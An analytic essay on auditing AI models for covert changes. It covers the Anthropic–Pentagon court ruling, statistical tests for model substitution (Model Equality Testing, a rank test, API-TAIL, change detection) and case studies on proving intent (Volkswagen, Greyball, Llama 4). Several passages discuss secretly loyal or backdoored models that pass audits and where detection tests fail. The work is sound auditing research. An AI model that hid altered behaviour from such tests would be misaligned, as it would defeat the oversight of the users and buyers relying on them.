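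The two laws define a supply-chain risk in similar words, but the law in the California case covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage a system or "otherwise subvert" it, while the 2018 law covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it. Anthropic argued that Congress wrote both laws to stop hostile saboteurs.

The majority disagreed about the 2018 law. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) explains its reasoning, though the publisher, CCIA, is a technology trade association that had supported Anthropic in the case. The majority read "manipulate" as arranging, operating or controlling something skilfully, and "deny" as declining to allow something. Neither definition requires a bad motive or secrecy, so the majority judged Anthropic by what it does to the model, regardless of its reasons.

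On that reading, the D.C. Circuit didn't need to find that Anthropic would do anything in secret. Katsas gave three main reasons in his summary: Anthropic admits that it trains restrictions into Claude, those restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing tasks for government users, and a dispute over a military operation abroad had left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would perform as needed. The second reason presumably covers the refusals the CDC met.

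Judge Lin had described the dispute over the operation differently. In her account, an unnamed Anthropic executive had asked a contractor about Claude's use in an operation, nobody at Anthropic tried to stop it, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon before the designation that he had no objection.

At the oral argument in May, Katsas had already set aside the question of access. He told the lawyers to forget about the kill switch, because the Pentagon would still worry that the model was unpredictable, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. The government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, said there was a real prospect that Anthropic would draw new red lines.

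The majority had a point that Anthropic's lack of access doesn't answer. Anthropic trains Claude to follow broad principles, such as respect for privacy and political freedom, as well as specific prohibitions. Refusals that come from this training are built into the delivered weights and need no signal from Anthropic. Broad principles also make it hard for anyone, including Anthropic, to list in advance everything the model will refuse to do.

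The America First Policy Institute, which supported the government, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a vendor's power to withhold or alter important technology can be an operational risk even if the vendor doesn't intend sabotage. That is true, but the risk applies to every vendor of a black-box model, so it is a better reason for careful testing and a second supplier than for excluding one company.

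Henderson dissented solely on the meaning of the law, concluding from its wording and history that Congress meant "nefarious actors" who commit subversive acts by deception. CCIA quotes her as saying that the majority's definition makes a contractor a definite manipulator, rather than just a risk, as soon as the contractor is willing and able to enforce restrictions that the Pentagon considers unreasonable.

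Her distinction matters for detecting covert changes because a customer can read, test and reject a restriction in a contract, but not a hidden one. If the law treats both as manipulation, vendors have less reason to write their restrictions down, and customers could find it harder to tell which refusals come from hidden restrictions. It isn't clear how many vendors would react this way, since most also have other customers who want to know the limits.

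### Where the cases stand

Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on October 13 to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes Anthropic's argument that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of a bad motive.

The case was still open in mid-November, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take it up, because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases is a small number to predict from.

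In California, the government had appealed Judge Lin's preliminary March order, and both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. For now, the designation Judge Lin struck down is void, and the one under the 2018 law stands. The two courts applied different laws, so both rulings could be correct.

### What the Pentagon can test

Many of the usual explanations for a change don't apply to a static model on servers that the vendor can't reach. If Claude Gov answered a question differently in June than in May, the cause couldn't be Anthropic's A/B tests, its staged rollouts or a new filter on its own servers. The cause could still be chance, rounding, or a change that the Pentagon or a contractor had made to the instructions, the hardware or the surrounding software. An insider at either one could make such a change covertly, even with the vendor kept out.

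A change by Anthropic would therefore have to be in the model when it arrived. The Pentagon can look for one before it installs anything. If a model misbehaves on a share *f* of prompts, the chance that *N* independent test prompts all miss it is

(1 − f)^N

If a model misbehaves on a fraction f of prompts, the chance that a test of N random prompts finds no bad answers falls to 5% when N is about 3/f. If the testers send 3,000 prompts and every answer is fine, they can be 95% confident that the model misbehaves on fewer than one in 1,000 prompts. The Pentagon could still get up to 1,000 bad answers in a million requests. The result applies only to prompts like the ones in the test. If the behaviour depends on a situation that comes up once in 100,000 prompts, the chance that 3,000 random prompts include it is about 3%.

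Testers do much better when they know what to look for. If Claude refuses half of all requests for a certain kind of mission plan, testers who make five such requests have a 97% chance of seeing at least one refusal. The Pentagon's fears were of this specific kind, which supports Judge Lin's confidence in its tests. But a model could also give slightly worse plans without refusing, and detecting that takes hundreds of comparisons and an expert to judge them. A secretly loyal model can also pass an audit of its answers, so a clean test can greatly reduce suspicion but can't eliminate it.

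Anthropic can show that it has no access to the Pentagon's copy of the model, because access needs a connection that an engineer can look for. It can't rule out hidden behaviour in the same way, because nobody knows how to fully read the billions of numbers that make up the model. Attestation, a technical check on which software is running, could confirm that the Pentagon has the file Anthropic delivered, but not what Anthropic trained the model to do. Anthropic could open its training records to inspectors, but they would have to trust that the records were complete.

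Each update raises the question of covert changes again. With an ordinary program, a reviewer can read the lines that the vendor changed. A new Claude model replaces the old one entirely, so its answers will differ in thousands of ways, nearly all of them innocent. The Pentagon can run both models on the same tasks and ask Anthropic to explain the differences that matter. It can also refuse the new model and keep the one it has already tested, but then its staff have to work with an older model than everyone else.

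## Testing from outside whether two users get the same model

Users of a public chatbot see only its answers, while the Pentagon can run an old model and a new one side by side before it installs anything. If the woman who asked about the carbon tax and her friend abroad suspect they are getting different models, they each have to collect many answers and compare the two sets.

Researchers have developed several ways to test from outside whether users get the same model, mostly to catch companies that sell access to one model and deliver a cheaper one. API-TAIL, a method released in October 2026, is the best so far at telling a cheating company from an honest one with unusual settings. But it works only on models whose weights are public, and it tests whether the model has been swapped for another, not whether it is biased.

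### Comparing two sets of answers

A *two-sample test* checks whether two sets of observations could have come from the same source. The sample-size rule in the opening section is for a simple version, in which readers mark each answer as slanted or not. This test works if the tester knows what to look for. To detect any kind of difference, she needs to measure how far apart the two sets of texts are.

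One way is to line up two answers and count the positions where they have the same character. Answers from one model to one question often begin alike, so they tend to match in more places than answers from two different models. The tester averages this count over all pairs of the first user's answers (*a*), all pairs of the second user's answers (*b*), and all pairs with one answer from each user (*c*). The distance between the two sets is then

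D = a + b − 2c

If both users get the same model, answers match in about as many places across the two users' sets as within each set, and D is about zero. If answers match in 30 places on average within each user's set but in only 26 across the two, D is 8.

Chance alone can also push D above zero. To find out how far, the tester pools all the answers, splits them at random into two new sets, calculates D again, and repeats this 1,000 times. The shuffled sets differ only by chance. If the real D is larger than 950 of the 1,000 shuffled values, she can report a difference with a false-alarm rate of about 5%.

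*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) used this distance to check companies that sell access to open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to run. Such a company can save money by *quantizing* the model, which means storing each weight with fewer digits. In simulations with 25 prompts and about ten answers to each, the test had a median power of 77.4% to detect quantized and otherwise altered versions. It also detected a Llama model that the researchers had trained further on code, even though the test prompts came from Wikipedia.

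They then tested 31 commercial endpoints from nine companies in the summer of 2024. An endpoint is the address where a company offers one particular model, and these served four of Meta's Llama models. Eleven gave answers that differed from those of the weights Meta had published: all four of Perplexity's endpoints, three of Amazon's four, two of Groq's four, and one each from Fireworks and Replicate. The paper discloses that Percy Liang had co-founded Together AI, whose four endpoints all passed. No provider heard about the results before publication.

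The test showed that the 11 endpoints were different, but not why. Some of the differences were large. Perplexity's version of the smallest Llama 3 model was about as far from Meta's version as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. Still, a company could get such a result by quantizing a model, changing a setting or making a mistake. These services have also probably changed a good deal since 2024.

### Ranking one answer among a hundred

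*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that needs only one answer to each prompt, whereas Model Equality Testing needs several. Sending each prompt once looks more like ordinary use, so a dishonest provider is less likely to recognise the test.

For each of 100 prompts, the tester gets one answer from the provider and generates 100 answers by running the real model herself. She scores each answer by how far down its tokens fall in the real model's ranking of likely next tokens. She then ranks the provider's answer among her own, from 0 for the lowest score to 1 for the highest. If the provider runs the same model, its answer is equally likely to have any rank, so the 100 ranks should spread evenly between 0 and 1. If it runs a different model, the ranks may bunch together.

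A standard formula, the Cramér–von Mises statistic, measures the unevenness:

ω² = 1/(12n) + Σ [ (2i − 1)/(2n) − r₍ᵢ₎ ]²

Here n is the number of prompts and r₍ᵢ₎ is the i-th smallest rank. If the ranks were evenly spaced, r₍ᵢ₎ would equal (2i − 1)/(2n), so ω² grows as the ranks move away from even spacing.

Zhu and colleagues averaged the test's power over every share of replaced answers from 0 to 100%. The average was about 0.64 for a Llama model with its weights cut to 4 bits, but only 0.05, no better than chance, for two other models cut to 8 bits. It rose to between 0.86 and 0.90 when the model had hidden instructions to ignore its safety rules. Instructions that affect nearly every answer seem to be easier to detect than mild compression.

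The ranking test also raised fewer false alarms over a trivial formatting difference. When the researchers tested Mistral's model on a Hugging Face service, the older test flagged it in every trial and the ranking test flagged it in 19%. The service was leaving out the space at the start of each answer, which shifted every character by one place. After the researchers restored the space, the older test flagged it in 21% of trials.

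### Why honest providers fail

Both tests check whether two sources are exactly the same, and with enough answers they almost always find a difference. Acharyya, Priebe and Helm (2025), in *Testing for LLM response differences*, asked a small Llama model whether the statistician RA Fisher was great, and it said yes 87.0% of the time. When they reworded the question slightly and wrote the name as "R.A. Fisher", it said yes 94.8% of the time. About 220 answers to each wording would be enough to detect this difference by the sample-size rule, even though it wouldn't matter to anyone asking the question.

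Providers differ in similar ways. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) describes a test that could distinguish 14 of 15 pairs of companies serving the same open-weight model. The causes were differences in quantization and in the low-level code that runs the model. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025), Cai, Shi and colleagues switched off random sampling and sent 100 questions to their own copies of two models and to several providers. The answers never matched exactly.

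A tester who treats every difference as suspicious will therefore accuse nearly everyone. She needs to test the composite null hypothesis from the opening section, which is that the claimed model produced the answers under some configuration c in the set C of legitimate configurations. To reject it, she has to show that the answers fit no configuration in C.

Gao and colleagues had already done this with two configurations, Meta's weights at full precision and at half precision. They flagged an endpoint only if it differed from both, so an honest provider using either one would rarely be flagged. The rule also made cheating harder to catch, and the problem grows as more configurations are accepted, because a cheating provider's model has more chances to resemble one of them.

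### How API-TAIL works

*API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, describes a way to use a long list without losing most of the test's power. The method relies on a difference between substitution and the settings an honest provider might change. Raising the temperature or discouraging repetition shifts all the answers a little, while sending one request in ten to a cheaper model leaves most answers normal and makes a few look very odd.

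The tester sends the provider 200 different prompts and gets one answer to each. She runs the claimed model on her own machine and feeds it each prompt with the provider's answer. This gives her the probability the model assigns to each token in that answer. The *surprisal* of a token is minus the logarithm of that probability, so an unlikely token has a high surprisal.

She then gives the whole answer a score:

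z(T) = Σ (sₜ − Hₜ) / √( Σ σₜ² )

For the token at position t, sₜ is its surprisal at temperature T, Hₜ is the average surprisal the model would produce there, and σₜ² is the variance. The score measures, in standard deviations, how much more surprising an answer is than the model's own answers usually are.

Suppose an answer has 30 tokens, and at each one the model gives 90% probability to one word and 10% to another. The likely word has a surprisal of 0.11 and the unlikely one 2.30. An honest answer contains three unlikely words on average, and an answer with exactly three scores zero. An answer with eight scores just above 3, and about 0.8% of honest answers score that high or higher.

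Now suppose an honest provider uses a temperature of 1.5. The probabilities become about 81% and 19%, and a typical answer has between five and six unlikely words. If the tester wrongly assumes a temperature of 1, about 38 of the 200 answers will score above 3, and she will probably accuse the provider falsely. If she scores the same answers at 1.5, she can expect fewer than one to score above 3.

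The tester doesn't know what temperature the provider used, so she tries every value from 0.30 to 1.80 in steps of 0.01 and keeps the one that brings the sum of the 200 scores closest to zero. A few answers from another model don't change this fitted temperature much. In one setting, replacing 10% of the answers moved it from about 0.50 to 0.57. The other model's answers still stand out at the fitted temperature, so she counts how many answers score above 3.

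To decide how many odd answers are too many, the auditor runs the claimed model under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations, including different temperatures, limits on unlikely words, penalties for repetition, a default set of instructions and some quantized weights. For each one, she simulates 2,000 audits of an honest provider and finds the count of odd answers that 95% of them don't exceed. Some configurations produce more odd answers than others, and she doesn't know which one the provider uses, so she takes the largest of these counts as her threshold. She flags the provider only if its count is higher.

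The thresholds ranged from 5 to 8 odd answers in 200. If the scores followed a normal distribution exactly, an honest provider would produce about one odd answer in 740, so most of that allowance covers the differences between configurations.

### What API-TAIL detected

Mei and colleagues tested two open-weight models, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B and Google's Gemma-4-31B, through OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests on to many providers. They used answers of up to 30 tokens at a fixed temperature and answers of up to 400 tokens with each provider's default settings.

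| Claimed model and answer length | Flag if more than | Highest false-alarm rate | Power against the main substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, short | 7 of 200 | 0.035 | 0.33 |
| Qwen, long | 5 of 200 | 0.002 | 0.69 |
| Gemma, short | 8 of 200 | 0.003 | 0.89 |
| Gemma, long | 5 of 200 | 0.069 | 1.00 |

The false-alarm rates come from 26 endpoints assumed to be honest, 17 for Qwen and 9 for Gemma. The highest rate was 0.069, within the limit of 0.10 that the researchers had set. They couldn't inspect the services to confirm that they were honest, so they relied on the providers' descriptions and a short check that each endpoint obeyed the temperature setting. But hidden cheating would probably have raised the number of flags, so the low rates are still reassuring.

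The power figures are for a provider that replaces 10% of its answers. The tests covered 16 combinations of claimed model, substitute model and answer length. In 13 of them, the method had a power of at least 0.69 with 200 requests, and the median was 0.99. An audit cost less than 16 cents in fees and took two to eight minutes on one graphics chip.

In these power tests, the researchers simulated a cheating provider by mixing real answers from the substitute with answers they had generated from the claimed model in one standard configuration. A provider that cheats and also uses unusual settings might be harder or easier to catch.

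The two older tests did far worse. The researchers gave them the same list of legitimate configurations and the same 200 requests, and neither detected 10% substitution on short answers in any trial. The researchers had adapted these competing methods themselves, so some caution is reasonable. But they also ran Model Equality Testing on Qwen in a form closer to its original design, and it still detected nothing when the provider replaced 25% of the answers. Cai and colleagues had found a similar weakness in 2025 without a long list of configurations. When a quantized model supplied 20% of the answers, the test flagged the provider about as often as it would flag an honest one.

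### What API-TAIL missed

The three weak results for API-TAIL all involved the same substitute, Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release of the claimed model and the same size. On short answers, API-TAIL's power was 0.33 for the copy from an outside provider and 0.42 for the copy from the developer's own platform. With 400 requests, these rose to 0.62 and 0.71.

On long answers, the method detected the outside provider's copy 69% of the time but never detected the developer's copy. Doubling the requests to 400 didn't help, and when the substitute wrote a quarter of the answers, the detection rate was still only 7%. Both sources were supposed to be serving the same model, so the difference probably comes from how the developer's platform runs it. A provider that quietly kept some customers on last year's model could therefore pass the test.

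API-TAIL also flagged some providers that, as far as anyone knows, weren't substituting anything. According to its documentation, one Qwen endpoint adds its own instructions to every request. API-TAIL flagged it in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with long ones. It also flagged five of six unusual Gemma endpoints in 13% to 53% of audits with long answers. These endpoints used heavily compressed weights or ignored the temperature setting.

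These endpoints were not among the 26, because the researchers had set them aside beforehand as special cases. That is a fair way to measure the method, but the results depend heavily on what counts as legitimate. When the researchers took repetition penalties off their list, the false-alarm rate for the Qwen developer's own endpoint rose from 3.5% to 27% on short answers. They knew from an earlier study that the developer used such a penalty, but an auditor who didn't know might have accused the developer of serving a fake version of its own model.

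The auditor could also add the documented instructions to her list, and that endpoint would probably pass. But this might raise the threshold for everyone, which would make cheating easier. Accepting too many instructions as legitimate is also risky, because people can use them to alter a model's behaviour. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) cites three incidents in 2025 in which Grok ran with modified instructions because of rogue employees or bad updates. If an auditor lets a provider add to the list after seeing the results, a slanted instruction could end up on it. Mei and colleagues fixed their list and thresholds before scoring any of the collected answers, and other auditors should do the same.

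### What tolerance costs

A tester can apply the same idea to a count of slanted answers by allowing for some difference between legitimate variants. If legitimate variants never differed, distinguishing a 10% rate of slanted answers from a 15% rate would take the usual 700 answers from each account.

But suppose she finds that honest variants already differ by up to 4 percentage points. A gap of 4 points then proves nothing, and she has to show that the real gap is larger than that. Only 1 of the 5 points counts. If t is the tolerance and δ is the difference between the two rates, the sample-size rule becomes

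n ≈ 16 p(1 − p) / (δ − t)²

The difference that counts is one-fifth as large, so she needs 25 times as many answers, or about 17,500 from each account.

| Honest variants differ by up to | Part of a 5-point gap that counts | Answers needed from each account |
|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 5 points | 700 |
| 1 point | 4 points | about 1,100 |
| 2 points | 3 points | about 1,900 |
| 3 points | 2 points | about 4,400 |
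| 4 points | 1 point | 17,500 |
| 5 points | none | no number is enough |

A test that looks only for an increase needs about a fifth fewer answers, but the pattern is the same.

The tolerance therefore matters more than almost anything else in the test. The two wordings of the Fisher question differed by 7.8 points, and a tolerance that wide would make a 5-point slant impossible to prove. But if both accounts send identical questions, the tester doesn't have to allow for wording. She should keep everything she can the same and allow only for differences she can't control, such as the hardware and any experiments the company admits to running.

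*An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) describes a test that works like a series of bets and tolerates small differences. The tester starts with an imaginary dollar. Before each batch of answers, she bets that she can tell the two versions apart by some score, such as how toxic an answer is. If she reaches $20, she can stop and report a difference. If the versions are the same, no betting strategy makes money on average, so the chance that she ever reaches $20 and raises a false alarm is at most 5%. To allow for honest variation, the test reduces her winnings by a fixed percentage in every round, so that small differences don't make her money.

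The researchers set their strictest tolerance by changing only the sampling settings of a Llama model and measuring how far its toxicity scores moved. With tolerances at that end of the range, the test detected all five versions that they had fine-tuned on unrelated tasks, in every run. It detected fewer as they raised the tolerance towards the real distance between two versions. The tester can stop as soon as she has enough evidence, so she needs few answers to detect a large difference but a great many to detect one barely above the tolerance.

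### Finding someone who has the altered version

All these calculations assume that the tester has at least one account with the altered version. If a company gives that version to 2% of users at random, the chance that at least one of two friends comparing answers has it is only about 4%. A 95% chance of including at least one user who has it requires about 149 randomly chosen users. A single auditor opening new accounts would need the same number of accounts.

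She also has to compare each tester with all the others instead of pooling their answers. If three of the 149 have the altered version and it raises their rate of slanted answers from 10% to 15%, the average for the whole group rises by only 0.1 percentage points. With 149 comparisons, she needs a much stricter threshold for each one to keep the overall false-alarm rate at 5%. By the same reasoning as the sample-size rule, each tester would have to collect about 860 answers, or roughly 128,000 in all. About 26 answers each would be enough to detect a blatant change, from 10% to 50%.

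These figures also depend on the testers being a random sample of users. Volunteers who share an organisation's account could all get the same version, and if the company chose the affected users by country or employer, 149 people from elsewhere would find nothing. Starting with people who have complained may work better, because they are more likely to have the altered version. The tester would then need new model answers from their accounts, since the answers that prompted the complaints are bound to look bad.

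### Models with secret weights

API-TAIL and the ranking test both require the tester to run the claimed model herself. She can do that with Qwen or Gemma, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish the weights of GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4. Without the weights, she can't calculate how unlikely an answer is under the model. She also can't generate answers under a list of legitimate configurations, which she needs to set the threshold.

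An outside tester can run an ordinary two-sample test comparing one user's answers with another's. Shuffling the answers between the two users shows how much difference to expect by chance, but not how much to expect from legitimate variation between accounts. To estimate that, the tester could collect answers from many ordinary accounts and measure how much they usually differ. If one account stood out, the tester would know that it was unusual, but its owner might simply be in an A/B test.

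Several researchers without access to the weights have used a trusted source as the reference instead. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) compares answers from unofficial resellers that claim to offer models such as GPT-5 with answers from the official service. At one reseller, the answers from both GPT-5 and GPT-4o-mini differed from the official ones on two sets of test questions. The paper warns that passing the test doesn't certify a reseller as faithful, because the test covers only the sampled questions.

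Zhang and colleagues' method also needs only a trusted endpoint. They ask for random numbers, which language models are bad at producing, and each model's answers show their own pattern. They simulated a dishonest service by mixing answers from pairs of models drawn from a set of 17. With 80 requests, their test had an average power of 0.85 to detect a substitute that wrote 30% of the answers, and they could usually identify the substitute. That result excludes 54 of the 272 pairs, in which the models were too closely related or the claimed model had no distinctive pattern.

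This works well against a reseller, because the tester can trust the company that made the model. If she suspects that company of treating its users differently, she has no trusted source left. The official endpoint could be serving the altered version, or it could be serving the normal one while the chatbot serves something else.

An outside tester may have more success comparing a service's current outputs with its past ones. Chauvin and colleagues search for prompts on which a model's two most likely first words are almost exactly tied. At temperature zero, the model sometimes gives one word and sometimes the other, and even a tiny change to the weights can break the tie. The researchers watched 53 endpoints for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. One matched a public notice from Together AI, which had replaced a Mistral model with a different, larger one. At the prices they paid,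 hourly checks would cost about 52 cents per endpoint per year.

The method detects changes made for any reason, so a tester can learn when something changed but not whether the change was legitimate. It also depends on a very low temperature, which developers can't set on GPT-6 Astra. Cai and colleagues concluded that no software method was reliable against a provider determined to avoid detection, and suggested trusted hardware, which can prove what program it is running.

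### A slant on a few topics

Even with the weights, API-TAIL would be a poor way to find a slant on carbon taxes. Suppose 1% of the prompts in an audit concern climate policy. Of 200 answers, two might be slanted, but the method flags a provider only when at least six look odd, so those two couldn't trigger a flag by themselves, however strange they were.

The tester could ask 200 questions about carbon taxes instead, after working out a new threshold for those questions. But the slanted answers might not stand out, because the score measures how unlikely the words are under the claimed model, and any good model can write a fluent case against a carbon tax. If the slant affected every answer by a similar amount, the fitted temperature might also absorb part of it. The method easily flagged the endpoint that added its own instructions, but nobody seems to have tested whether it can detect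 a political slant.

The betting test is closer to what she needs, because she chooses which behaviour to score. She could replace the toxicity score with one for political balance and compare two accounts without knowing anything about the weights. Richter and colleagues caution that their test isn't designed to find very isolated changes, such as a backdoor that responds only to a particular phrase. The test can find a slant on carbon taxes if she asks about carbon taxes, but she has to work out for herself which subjects to ask about.

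The number of answers she needs also depends on whether the altered ones contain a "tell", which is Zhang and colleagues' term for something that normal answers don't contain. Suppose 5% of an account's answers about carbon taxes are altered, and half of those recommend a particular oil company's report, which the normal version never mentions. The tell then appears in 2.5% of answers, so 120 answers give her a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. If 10% of normal answers also recommend the report, the alterations raise the rate only to 12%, and she needs about 3,900 answers from each account.

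Some changes produce answers that the normal model never gives, so a single such answer is enough to reveal the change. If these answers appear half as often, the tester needs twice as many answers to find one, rather than the usual four times as many. A careful reader who notices one strange recommendation could therefore reduce the number of questions needed by thousands, provided the normal model never makes that recommendation.

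## From a measured difference to proof of intent

Suppose the woman who asked about the carbon tax is that careful reader. The model keeps recommending one oil company's report on her account but never on her friend's. After a few hundred answers from each account, she is sure the difference is real, but she still can't say that anyone at the AI company did anything wrong.

To show that somebody made a covert change, she has to establish four claims:

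1. The two accounts get different answers.
2. The answers differ because the accounts get different variants.
3. Someone chose to give her account that variant.
4. Whoever chose it had a purpose that they concealed from people entitled to know it.

Each claim can be true while the next one is false. The two users can get different answers from the same variant if the chatbot searches the web and finds different pages for each. Anthropic's routing error in August 2025 gave some programmers a different variant that nobody had chosen for them. In an ordinary A/B test, someone chooses the variants, but for a purpose that colleagues can usually look up.

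Collecting more answers helps only with the first claim. For the second, she has to rule out the other causes one at a time or inspect the software, as the developer who found the plan-mode experiment did. The third requires a record of who changed which setting, and the fourth requires evidence of what those people knew. The Pentagon skipped the earlier steps when it argued about Anthropic's motives.

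In three well-documented cases, investigators or critics proved or nearly proved the fourth claim. Only one of the cases involves a chatbot, and none involves a secret loyalty.

### Volkswagen

In 2006, Volkswagen supervisors in charge of designing a diesel engine for the American market realised that they couldn't meet strict new limits on nitrogen oxides with a car that enough people would buy. Their engineers wrote software that recognised the official laboratory test by its driving pattern. The car ran its emissions controls properly during the test but cut them back on the road, where it sometimes emitted 35 times as much nitrogen oxides as the standards allowed. Volkswagen admitted all this in its *Rule 11 Plea Agreement* with the Department of Justice, which it signed in January 2017.

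Outside researchers at West Virginia University had established the first claim by March 2014. They drove three diesel cars on ordinary roads and measured the exhaust. Two of the cars, both from the Volkswagen group, emitted up to about 40 times the laboratory limit.

The difference could have had an innocent cause, since real drivers climb hills and accelerate hard, and two cars are a small sample. The California Air Resources Board (CARB), working with the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), ran its own tests and asked Volkswagen increasingly detailed questions. In October 2014, Volkswagen employees blamed driving patterns and technical issues, and the company kept offering explanations and fixes until mid-2015. It also told regulators and customers that a software update was meant to improve the cars, but the update made the cars better at recognising a test by checking whether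 anyone was turning the steering wheel.

An explanation can be wrong without being a lie. CARB could find out that an explanation was wrong by retesting the cars, but it couldn't learn from the results whether Volkswagen's engineers were lying or confused.

CARB got further because Volkswagen couldn't sell its 2016 models without certificates from the regulators, who threatened to withhold them. On August 18, 2015, Volkswagen supervisors approved a script for concealing the software at the next day's meeting with CARB. At the meeting, an employee disobeyed his instructions and told CARB that some cars treated their emissions differently in the laboratory and on the road, which established the second claim. On September 3, a supervisor admitted that Volkswagen had installed the software, which established the third. The California Air Resources Board's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of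 Clean Air Act Violations* credits the university's measurements with starting the investigation and reports that the admission came after the agencies had demanded an explanation.

Even then, the supervisor gave the false impression that he had only just learned of the software. Proving the fourth claim took a criminal investigation, with hundreds of interviews and many old documents. In an email of May 2006, an engineer had described the function as "pure" cycle-beating, meaning its only use was to defeat the test. At a meeting that November, a supervisor decided to go ahead and told those present, in substance, not to get caught. Employees destroyed files in August 2015, when they expected an order to preserve them, but Volkswagen's lawyers and investigators recovered many of them. The company pleaded guilty to conspiracy, obstruction of justice and importing the cars using false statements,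 according to the Department of Justice.

The regulators also had a rule that didn't depend on motive. A manufacturer had to list and justify every device that adjusted the emissions controls in response to conditions such as speed or temperature. A device that weakened the controls in normal driving generally counted as a *defeat device* unless the manufacturer could show a permitted reason, such as protecting the engine. CARB and the EPA could therefore refuse a certificate without knowing what anyone had intended in 2006.

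Unlike a secret loyalty, Volkswagen's software had one fixed trigger and one fixed response, with no tendency to advance the company's interests in other situations. It was also in about 585,000 cars, so a researcher with the right equipment could have found the emissions gap in almost any of them. Nitrogen oxide emissions also have a legal limit in grams, but nobody has set a limit on how often a chatbot may recommend an oil company's report.

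### Uber's Greyball

Uber began operating in Portland, Oregon, in December 2014 without a permit. On the evening of December 5, a city official went to a concert hall and booked four Uber rides within half an hour, but all four drivers cancelled.

If drivers cancel one booking in five, four cancellations in a row happen by chance about once in 625 tries. But the four bookings weren't independent, because concert traffic could have given every driver the same reason to cancel. The official swore to the facts in an affidavit, and the city filed it in court that month. Nobody outside Uber seems to have explained the cancellations for more than two years.

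On March 3, 2017, the New York Times revealed the cause, drawing on insiders and internal documents. Uber used a tool called Greyball to show selected people a false version of its app. The tool could show them that no cars were available or cancel their requests (Fortune, 2017). Uber looked for officials by checking which accounts were opened near enforcement agencies and which credit cards seemed to belong to government workers.

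Five days later, Joe Sullivan, Uber's chief security officer, gave the company's account in *An update on “greyballing”* (2017). He said the technology hid the standard view of the app from individual riders and showed them a different one. He said Uber had used it to let employees test new features, run marketing promotions, prevent fraud and protect drivers from physical harm. He announced that Uber was banning its use against local regulators, though the ban would take some time to enforce because of how Uber's systems worked.

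Of the three cases, this is the closest to a covert change hidden among experiments, because the same tool served ordinary purposes and a concealed one. Sullivan's list was probably accurate. An engineer who came across the tool while setting up a promotion would have had no reason to worry. Someone had to see which accounts Uber had picked to learn what it had done in Portland.

According to the Portland Bureau of Transportation's *Greyball Audit Report* (2017), Uber gave an incomplete first reply, then admitted on April 21 that it had tagged 17 accounts. The bureau identified 16 of them as belonging to government officials. Three of the tagged riders had requested rides, and Uber had denied them 29 times in two weeks. A list made up almost entirely of officials suggests that someone was looking for officials, and Uber's admission removed the remaining doubt. A fraud filter could in principle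 catch an official, since booking cars only to inspect them is odd behavior for a customer, but it should also catch plenty of fraudsters.

Greyball is also not a secret loyalty, because people at Uber decided whom to deceive and the app only applied their list. The company's leadership wasn't the victim either, since Uber's general counsel had approved the tool.

### Meta's Llama 4 Maverick

In April 2025, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick for anyone to download. Meta's announcement included a score of 1417 on LMArena, also called Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard where people ask a question and vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers. The score briefly put Maverick in second place.

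Users soon noticed that the Maverick on the leaderboard behaved very differently from the one available elsewhere. Interconnects' *Llama 4* found the reason in Meta's own announcement. Meta had attributed the score to an "experimental chat version", which was a different model. Establishing the first three claims took only days because Meta had published the evidence itself.

LMArena then released more than 2,000 of the comparisons people had voted on. According to The Decoder (2025), the experimental version consistently wrote longer answers with more formatting and a lot of emoticons. The version Meta had released came 32nd when LMArena tested it.

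The purpose was fairly clear. In a statement that Willison (2025) quotes, LMArena said Meta had customised the model "to optimize for human preference" and should have made this clearer. Whether Meta *concealed* the purpose is harder to decide. Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*, despite its title, gives Meta's best defence. The leaderboard didn't specifically forbid customised models, the model's name included "Experimental", and Meta explained that it was trying out different versions. But Meta didn't mention that the results belonged to a model nobody could download.

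*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that the experimental version was one of many, with Meta privately testing 27 variants on the leaderboard in a single month before the release. LMArena let some companies test variants privately and publish only the results they liked, and it did not guarantee that a model on the leaderboard matched the public one. Several of the researchers disclose that they work for Cohere, a competitor with its own models on the leaderboard.

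Picking the highest scorer from many variants raises the reported score even if nobody tunes any of them for the test. Suppose 27 variants are equally good and random error in each score has a standard deviation of 10 points. The top score will be about 20 points above that variant's true level on average. A company can therefore get an inflated score without designing a variant to produce one, so an investigator needs to ask how many variants it tried.

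In January 2026, Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, provided more evidence about purpose. He told the Financial Times that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks to get better results, as Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'* reports. LeCun was in a position to know, but he was leaving to found his own company and, according to The Decoder's account of the interview, had little good to say about Meta's AI work. His remarks make it more likely that the team meant to mislead. They weren't needed to show that the label was inadequate, because LMArena had already concluded that it was.

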